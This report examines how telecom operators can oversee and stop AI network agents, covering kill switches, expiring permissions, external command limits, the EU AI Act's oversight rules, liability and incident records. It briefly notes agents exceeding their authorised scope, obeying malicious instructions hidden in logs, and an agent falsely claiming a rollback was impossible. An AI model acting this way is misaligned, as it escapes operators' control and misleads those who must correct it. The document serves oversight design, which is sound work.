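Many routers can apply a change provisionally and restore the old configuration unless the engineer or agent confirms the change in time. In NETCONF, an internet standard for configuring network equipment, this is called a confirmed commit, and the default wait is ten minutes. It is particularly useful when a change cuts off the person who made it, since they can't then send a confirmation or undo the change remotely. Rogers hadn't configured automatic rollback on the routers involved in its outage. Xona Partners aren't sure it would have helped on the routers that lost the filter, and restoring the filter wouldn't necessarily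 have brought back core routers that had already crashed.

A kill switch ends the agent's program altogether. The NGMN Alliance requires it to start a "controlled, orderly shutdown sequence" that protects the live network and saves the logs, rather than simply crash the system.

A kill switch can cause harm if it stops an agent partway through a change. Suppose an agent is moving 200 masts from a failing core gateway to a healthy one, 20 at a time. For each batch, it silences the alarms, disconnects the masts from the old gateway, connects them to the new one and turns the alarms back on. An engineer presses the kill switch when 80 masts have moved and the next 20 have left the old gateway but haven't joined the new one. If the agent stops immediately, those 20 masts have no connection to any core, and their alarms are still silenced. Unless the masts stop transmitting, which is known as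 wilting, nearby phones will stay connected to them and may be unable to call an ambulance.

In an orderly shutdown, the 20 masts either complete the move or return to the old gateway. The alarms come back on, and the engineer receives a list of which masts use which gateway. This takes longer, and the engineer may have pressed the switch because the agent can't be trusted to finish anything. A separate, simpler program should therefore carry out the shutdown, using the network's own logs and steps that engineers have already tested. It should stop after a set time, perhaps two minutes, and hand any remaining masts to a person.

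If an agent has only made a mistake, a sensible order is to pause it, bring unfinished changes to a safe point, revoke its permissions, decide what to roll back and then shut it down. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the operator should revoke its permissions first, even if that leaves some masts stranded for a few minutes.

The NGMN Alliance also allows a kill switch to trigger automatically when a measurement, such as a performance figure or a sign that the agent is out of control, crosses a threshold. Performance figures are a poor trigger in an emergency outage because the outage pushes them past the threshold, and the switch might then shut down an agent whose repairs were helping. Measurements of the agent's own behaviour, such as its number of changes per minute or its attempts to use forbidden tools, are more reliable.

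### When the stop command can't get through

A kill switch is useless if its signal travels over the failed network. The agent may still be able to reach some of the equipment while the control room cannot reach the agent. The operator can give the switch an out-of-band link, but that link may fail too.

Short-lived permissions, which the NGMN Alliance favours, provide a second defence because they expire unless someone renews them. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes and the agent may make 12 changes an hour, each affecting at most 0.5% of masts. If the control room loses contact just after a renewal, the agent can make two more changes, affecting at most 1% of masts in total. The agent should start a change only if it can finish before the permission expires, or the expiry will have the same effect as an abrupt stop.

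Timers depend on clocks, which can fail, as Telstra's did in July 2026. Equipment whose date had jumped back 20 years might treat a permission from 2026 as still valid long after it should have expired, or reject it as not yet valid. A timer that counts down from the moment of issue avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the date.

Letting the agent's permissions expire also stops useful work. A mast that has lost the core needs to stop transmitting ("wilt") without waiting for approval, and an isolated region may need its antennas adjusted for hours. An operator can permanently allow a few such actions, provided they affect only local equipment and engineers have tested them in advance. Fixed local software can handle most of these actions, so the agent rarely needs the exemption.

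### Enforcing limits outside the agent

An operator can instruct an agent never to touch more than one region, but the agent may misread the instruction, follow a malicious one hidden in a log or make an exception to achieve its goal. AI developers reported several cases in 2026 of agents exceeding their authorised scope. The limit therefore has to be set where the agent can't change it, such as in the equipment's own list of commands that each account may use.

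The NGMN Alliance puts one check before the software that applies the operator's policies, to examine each request, and another after it, to examine the resulting command before it reaches the network. The second check matters because a sound decision can still lead to an invented or wrong command.

External checks can also fail. Facebook's audit tool was outside the system that sent the faulty command, but a bug in the tool let the command through. Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for one such tool to be a single point of failure. A second, cruder limit might have kept the backbone running, such as a rule in the routers' management system that no single command may disconnect more than one link between the same two sites.

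Such a rule limits how much of the network one action can affect. If a core has several identical units, the operator can let an agent restart only one at a time and require a successful test call before it restarts the next. It can also limit the agent to masts in one region, or to every second mast so that neighbouring masts still provide some coverage. The network's design can also limit the effects of a mistake. After Rogers splits its core, a mistake in one half should leave the other working, although the company will have two cores to maintain.

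In a staged rollout, an agent makes a change on 1% of masts, then 5%, 25% and finally all of them, with a check after each stage. If each of the first three checks takes ten minutes, they add at least half an hour to the change. That delay is acceptable on an ordinary night, but in an outage the agent could shorten the checks for masts that are already out of service, since a bad change can do them less harm.

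Staging can fail, as it did at Rogers. The company planned its upgrade in seven phases and completed the first five without trouble, but in the sixth, a change to a few routers disabled the whole core. A change to a few devices is still large if many customers depend on them. An agent should therefore work out what else relies on the equipment before treating a change as a small trial.

Rogers' risk assessment also gave too much weight to past success. The company had rated the first phase as high risk, but its algorithm took earlier successes into account and rated the sixth as low risk, so staff didn't need laboratory tests or senior approval before they deleted the filter. The earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was weak evidence that the sixth was safe.

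The NGMN Alliance's plans for agents carry a similar danger. The Alliance proposes to start agents under close supervision, or on a small part of the network, and give them more autonomy as their performance scores improve. This is sensible if operators grant autonomy separately for each type of action. With a single overall score, an agent could be allowed to change core routing because it had made thousands of successful antenna adjustments. The Alliance also warns that an agent that keeps learning may no longer pass a test it once passed, so operators would have to repeat the tests as well.

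### Running the network by hand

Once an engineer has stopped the agent, staff have to run the network without it. They can't make all the automatic adjustments by hand, so they need a simpler way of operating, such as fixed antenna settings that give acceptable coverage everywhere without constant tuning. The operator can store these settings on each mast's equipment, so the mast can return to them even when it has no contact with the control room.

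Engineers also need information that they normally look up online. After the Facebook outage, Mauch advised saving colleagues' numbers on one's phone, printing a list of emergency contacts and testing a second conference system. A phone network operator should probably also keep on hand SIM cards from competitors, recent copies of router configurations, a map of which systems depend on which, and instructions for logging in when the identity system is down. Copies go out of date quickly, so someone has to replace them after every important change.

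If the nearest engineer is two hours from a site, hands-on repairs there cannot begin for at least two hours. An operator can shorten this delay by stationing staff near its most important core sites or by paying a local contractor to be on call. Drills should also cover manual work, including logging in through a console server and restoring a configuration from a stored copy.

Tabletop drills may miss the most important failures. People meeting in a room with working phones, for example, are unlikely to discover that their phones would not work in an emergency. Xona Partners note that Rogers carried out several tabletop drills after the outage, and recommend more comprehensive exercises where possible.

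### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

Technical standards already cover part of this. The European standards body ETSI defines governance functions for closed loops in automated network management. These functions let an authorised person or system configure, activate or deactivate a loop and monitor its performance. Separate coordination functions handle conflicts between loops. A shared set of commands lets an operator control loops from several vendors in the same way. The operator still has to decide what happens to a half-finished change when someone deactivates a loop, and to keep a path open for the deactivation command.

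The standards also cover stopping a whole AI model better than stopping one bad instruction. Sharma's approval gate is meant to fill that gap. The NGMN Alliance, which doesn't write standards itself, asks the bodies that do for better guidance on overriding agents and for ways to certify and monitor them.

The most detailed advice on access to equipment comes from Xona Partners' non-binding recommendations to all Canadian operators. The firm advises them to separate the management network, physically and logically, from the one that carries customers' data, and to give the network operations centre and other critical sites backup links from other companies. It also advises them to limit the number of changes made in one night, use automatic rollback tools and give essential staff SIM cards from other operators.

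The CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, cites the company's own assurance that it has carried out all the measures. However, the assessment describes automatic rollback as working on Rogers' core routers in one passage and lists it as still under investigation in a table elsewhere.

In its 2024 resilience guidance, Britain's Ofcom asks operators to avoid single points of failure, build automatic failover into important sites, and have suitable processes, tools and training. A management network that depends on the core it manages conflicts with the first of these aims. The guidance describes how Ofcom expects operators to meet their legal duties but leaves them considerable freedom in network design. The Australian government's review of the 2023 Optus outage was more specific and referred directly to remote management access.

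An operator could follow all this advice and still have no tested way to stop an agent during an outage, because the access advice is mostly about people reaching equipment and the closed-loop standards mostly assume that the stop command will arrive. One exercise can test both access and the stop command. Engineers can cut the normal management path while an agent is partway through a harmless change on spare equipment, then try to stop the agent, find out what it has left unfinished and restore the old settings by hand.

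## What the law requires and who is answerable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires stop controls and trained supervisors for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most network agents probably fall outside that class, including some that could block emergency calls across a country. If an agent does block those calls, the operator is still answerable for the outage under telecoms law, which makes no exception for software that acted alone.

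### What counts as a safety component

Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, decides what the system is intended for, and its manuals and advertising count as evidence of that purpose. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer, so an operator that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

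Not every public phone network is critical digital infrastructure. According to *Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide from Austria's telecoms regulator, RTR, critical infrastructure generally belongs to a "critical entity", which a member state must designate under a separate EU directive. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would apply the second point only to systems meant for designated entities. Two operators could therefore run the same agent with only one subject to the high-risk rules. An operator doesn't have to tell its vendors whether it has been designated, so it may instead write the high-risk requirements into its contracts.

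The term "safety component" is harder to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the preamble, a system has no safety function if it serves only to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate work.

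The Commission's draft dates from May, before the amendment, and is narrower. Its test is whether the AI directly protects the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure, as a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre does. Systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load do not meet this test.

This is an odd test for a phone network, which can fail completely without physical damage. In the 2023 Optus outage, emergency calls failed although the equipment was intact. The Act's preamble describes safety components as protecting either physical integrity or "the health and safety of persons and property", so there is a good argument that the draft is too narrow. However, the same passage says that the infrastructure does not need safety components to function, which fits a fire alarm much better than an agent that runs the network.

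Sharma calls AI that manages critical telecoms infrastructure "likely high-risk", but he doesn't work through the definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) won't settle the matter even once they are final, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the draft itself states. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft in mid-November.

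### Saving energy, repairing faults and routing emergency calls

Under the draft, an energy-saving agent is not high-risk because it optimises the network. Yet such an agent could switch off the only cell with emergency coverage, as in Sharma's example. A lawyer could argue that this failure endangers people, which would make the agent high-risk under the second half of the definition. If a court agreed, almost any software that can switch off a mast would be high-risk. Legislators changed the definition partly to keep the class from becoming that broad.

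It is less certain whether a fault-repair agent is high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, excludes a tool that warns a power grid's control room of a coming outage. One reason is that the tool doesn't act by itself, so a false warning causes no outage. A repair agent does act by itself, and a wrong repair can cause one. But a vendor could fairly describe most such agents as automation that improves service, which the Omnibus excludes. The agent would come closer to being high-risk if the vendor advertised it as keeping emergency calls available, or if it also controlled the fire alarms in an exchange.

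The vendor can't avoid the classification by adding a human approval step, since that doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting a high-risk job among several agents wouldn't avoid it either, because the Commission would assess them together. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than prepare or support someone else's work (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026).

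The case for classifying an agent as a safety component is strongest when it controls emergency-call routing, because its purpose is to connect people in danger with help. A separate entry in Annex III, point 5(d), covers systems that evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. Under the Commission's draft, systems that carry emergency-call traffic fall outside that entry because they aren't "inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes", even if they affect availability. The draft doesn't specify whether they fall under the point on critical infrastructure, though its physical-integrity test suggests they don't.

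The Commission is less strict about roads, where it treats a system that controls traffic lights as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. An agent that sends every emergency call in a region down a dead route would prevent people there from calling an ambulance at all. It is hard to see why only the traffic-light system should be high-risk, and an operator would be wise to treat emergency-call routing as high-risk too until a court rules otherwise or the final guidelines exclude it.

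Even a much simpler agent, which never touches the network but ranks people whose emergency calls failed during an outage for police visits, might be high-risk under point 5(d). This resembles evaluating emergency calls and setting priorities for a police response. An agent that only compiled an unranked list would probably be exempt.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) still gives the December date and points out that legislators fixed it instead of tying it to the arrival of the standards. From 2 August 2028, AI inside regulated products, which can include radio equipment, may become high-risk by a different route.

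Agents already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to each type and model, so an operator could install another copy of an older agent in 2029 without taking on the duties. A fire alarm could stay exempt for years, but a network agent may get a new language model every few months, and providers and regulators could well disagree about whether that is a significant change.

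### Article 14 in an outage

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its fourth paragraph lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The people overseeing the system must understand its abilities and limits and be able to monitor it for anomalies. In an outage, the engineer therefore needs to know which measurements the agent has lost and which kinds of fault nobody has tested it on. A dashboard that runs over the failed core network would be little help with this.

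The people overseeing the agent must remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the provider's manual and a training course may not change what they do, as the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests. Drills in which the agent is sometimes wrong would be better evidence that an operator takes this requirement seriously.

The people overseeing the agent must be able to interpret its output correctly. An engineer who reads "link failure, 92%" needs to know whether the percentage is a measured success rate on similar faults or the language model's estimate, and what evidence there is against that diagnosis.

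The people overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They therefore need a way to run the network by hand and enough time to object. For a core restart, a rollback alone may not count as reversing the output.

Finally, they must be able to intervene or stop the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A network has no obvious safe state, so the provider has to define one for each kind of change, such as returning masts to their old gateway if a move is interrupted. The stop command also has to reach the agent when the core is down, but existing technical standards are mostly written on the assumption that it will.

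None of these items makes an agent wait for approval. The third paragraph requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Legislators wrote approval into the law where they wanted it. Under the fifth paragraph, two people must generally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition on street cameras, separately before anyone may act on it. There is no such rule for infrastructure, so a high-risk agent could adjust thousands of antennas while an engineer watched and still comply.

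If nobody can stop a core restart halfway or undo its effects, a person can override it only before it begins. Effective oversight of that action therefore probably requires a person's approval, or at least conditions that people have set and tested beforehand, though no court has yet ruled on this. A gate that consults only other software, as Sharma's can, supports oversight but can't provide it, because Article 14 concerns what people are able to do.

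Under Article 26, an operator, as the deployer, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer who has to wake a director before pausing the agent arguably lacks that authority. An operator that learns the system may endanger people must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

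### Binding duties and official advice

Other EU laws bind operators whether or not an agent is high-risk. The European Electronic Communications Code requires member states to make operators take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable. NIS 2, a directive on network security, covers serious outages as well as attacks. It requires operators to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. It also requires directors to approve and supervise the company's security measures. No US federal statute requires human oversight of network agents, but the FCC's rules on 911 calls and outage reports apply whatever caused the failure.

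Government advice deals more directly with agents and language models. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety, with failsafes that let the AI fail without stopping the plant. They advise strongly against using large language models to make safety decisions, and warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They wrote mainly for industrial plants, where a wrong command can cause an explosion, so their caution applies less clearly to a phone network, though it seems to fit an agent that decides whether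 to switch off, or "wilt", half-working masts.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and permissions, and choose checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. Because people may approve too readily, it also recommends training them and checking whether their oversight works.

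| Rule or advice | Status | Must a person approve the agent's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027, high-risk systems only | No, but people must be able to override and stop the system |
| Electronic Communications Code | Binding through national law | Not addressed |
| NIS 2 | Binding through national law | Not addressed |
| CISA and partners | Advice | Yes, for important safety decisions |
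| Singapore's framework | Advice | Yes, at checkpoints the organisation chooses |

Singapore's approach suits network agents better than the EU's classification does, because its checkpoints can treat an agent's actions differently. The AI Act classifies a whole system as high-risk or not according to its purpose, even though the same repair agent may tilt an antenna and then restart the core network.

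Advice can also acquire some legal weight. A regulator judging whether an operator took "all necessary measures" may look at what careful operators do, as the FCC did after AT&T's 2024 outage. An operator that let an agent restart its core without any checkpoint, against published advice, might struggle to defend that decision even if no law required a checkpoint.

### The operator, the vendor and the engineer

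Regulators generally pursue the operator because it has the legal duty to carry emergency calls. Nokia's engineers carried out the firewall upgrade that preceded the Optus outage of September 2025, but ACMA took Optus Mobile to court. An operator that blamed an agent would be in much the same position, and might make matters worse by drawing attention to how it had supervised the agent.

Customers rarely receive much compensation. Rogers credited its customers with five days of service after its 2022 outage, and AT&T offered $5 per affected account in 2024. Someone who couldn't reach an ambulance may have a far larger claim, but would usually have to prove that getting through would have changed the outcome. Coroners still face the same question over the Optus deaths.

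An injured person in the EU may soon be able to claim against the agent's vendor as well. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to show that a defect caused death, injury or certain other damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't cover an operator's lost revenue, and nobody has tested it on a case where a faulty agent causes a network outage and an emergency call fails as a result.

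The operator's claim against its vendor depends mostly on their contract. When Fierce Network asked who is liable if an AI change causes an outage, Nokia and Ericsson both said it depends on the design of the deployment, the commercial agreement, the authority granted to the agent, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. Their answer is accurate but not very helpful, and both companies could be defendants in such a case. A claim against the vendor does not change the operator's position towards its regulator.

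Who is answerable may depend most on the authority granted to the agent. Suppose a vendor supplies an agent for antenna settings and the operator later lets it restart core functions. If a restart fails, the vendor can say it never offered the agent for that job. In the EU, an operator that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk also takes on the provider's duties under the AI Act. If instead the vendor updates the language model without notice and the agent starts misreading alarms, the operator has the better argument that the vendor is responsible.

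Contracts commonly limit what a vendor has to pay. If a vendor capped its liability at one year's fees of €5 million, and an outage cost the operator €100 million, the operator would bear at least €95 million even if the vendor were entirely at fault. An operator can bargain for a higher cap, but it should also ask for notice of model changes, access to the vendor's records and a specialist on call during outages. These are probably cheaper to obtain and help before any dispute over liability begins.

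The engineer who approved the action usually has less legal exposure than the company, because employers are generally liable for mistakes that staff make in the course of their work. The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not directly on the engineer. The engineer can still lose their job or reputation, and in extreme cases gross negligence may be a crime.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An approval step can easily put an engineer in that position. If the engineer has two minutes, half the measurements and an agent's confident diagnosis, the record will name them as the approver, even though their approval shows little about who was at fault.

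It would be fairer to hold someone senior responsible for the conditions under which engineers approve an agent's actions. British banking already works roughly like this. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank managed a supplier properly before a disastrous IT migration. A telecom operator could name an executive who answers for each agent's permissions, staffing and drills. NIS 2 similarly allows directors to be held liable for breaching their supervisory duties.

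### What an investigation would need

Investigators can divide responsibility among these people and companies only if they can reconstruct what happened. Guy Lupo of TM Forum told TelecomTV that logs aren't enough, because a log may show that an event occurred without showing why. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of operators and other service providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence. TM Forum launched a voluntary certification for AI governance in October 2026, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this gap.

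| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and permissions at the time | Whether the agent stayed within its authority, and who had set it |
| Measurements the agent received, and their age | Whether the data were wrong or the agent misread them |
| The agent's queries and proposals, and the gate's checks | Which other causes it examined, and why the action went ahead |
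| Commands and replies from the equipment's own logs | What changed on the network |
| What the engineer saw, for how long, and the reply | Whether the engineer had a fair chance to object |
| Failed emergency calls, minute by minute | How much harm came from the repair and how much from the original fault |

The operator has to save these records as events happen. Asking the agent afterwards why it acted may produce a plausible but false account, as when Replit's agent said that a rollback was impossible. Running the model again may not help, since a language model can give a different answer to the same question. The records also need sequence numbers as well as times, because a clock fault like Telstra's could scramble the order of events. They need to be stored outside the network, or investigators will be as short of evidence as Rogers' engineers were.

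The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and requires providers and deployers to retain the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a serious outage. ACMA sued Optus ten months after the 2025 failure, and Ofcom fined BT thirteen months after BT's failure. An operator should therefore suspend routine deletion as soon as an emergency outage begins, while protecting the personal details of people who called for help.

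Storage cost is an obstacle mainly for detailed records. At AT&T's rate of 700,000 changes a day, 100-kilobyte records would take up about 13 terabytes in six months, which is cheap to store. If each record included 10 megabytes of measurements, the total would be about 1,300 terabytes. An operator could keep short records for antenna adjustments and full ones for anything that affects the core or emergency calls. To test whether the records are good enough, it can give those from one routine repair to an engineer who wasn't there and ask what the agent did, on what evidence and with whose permission.
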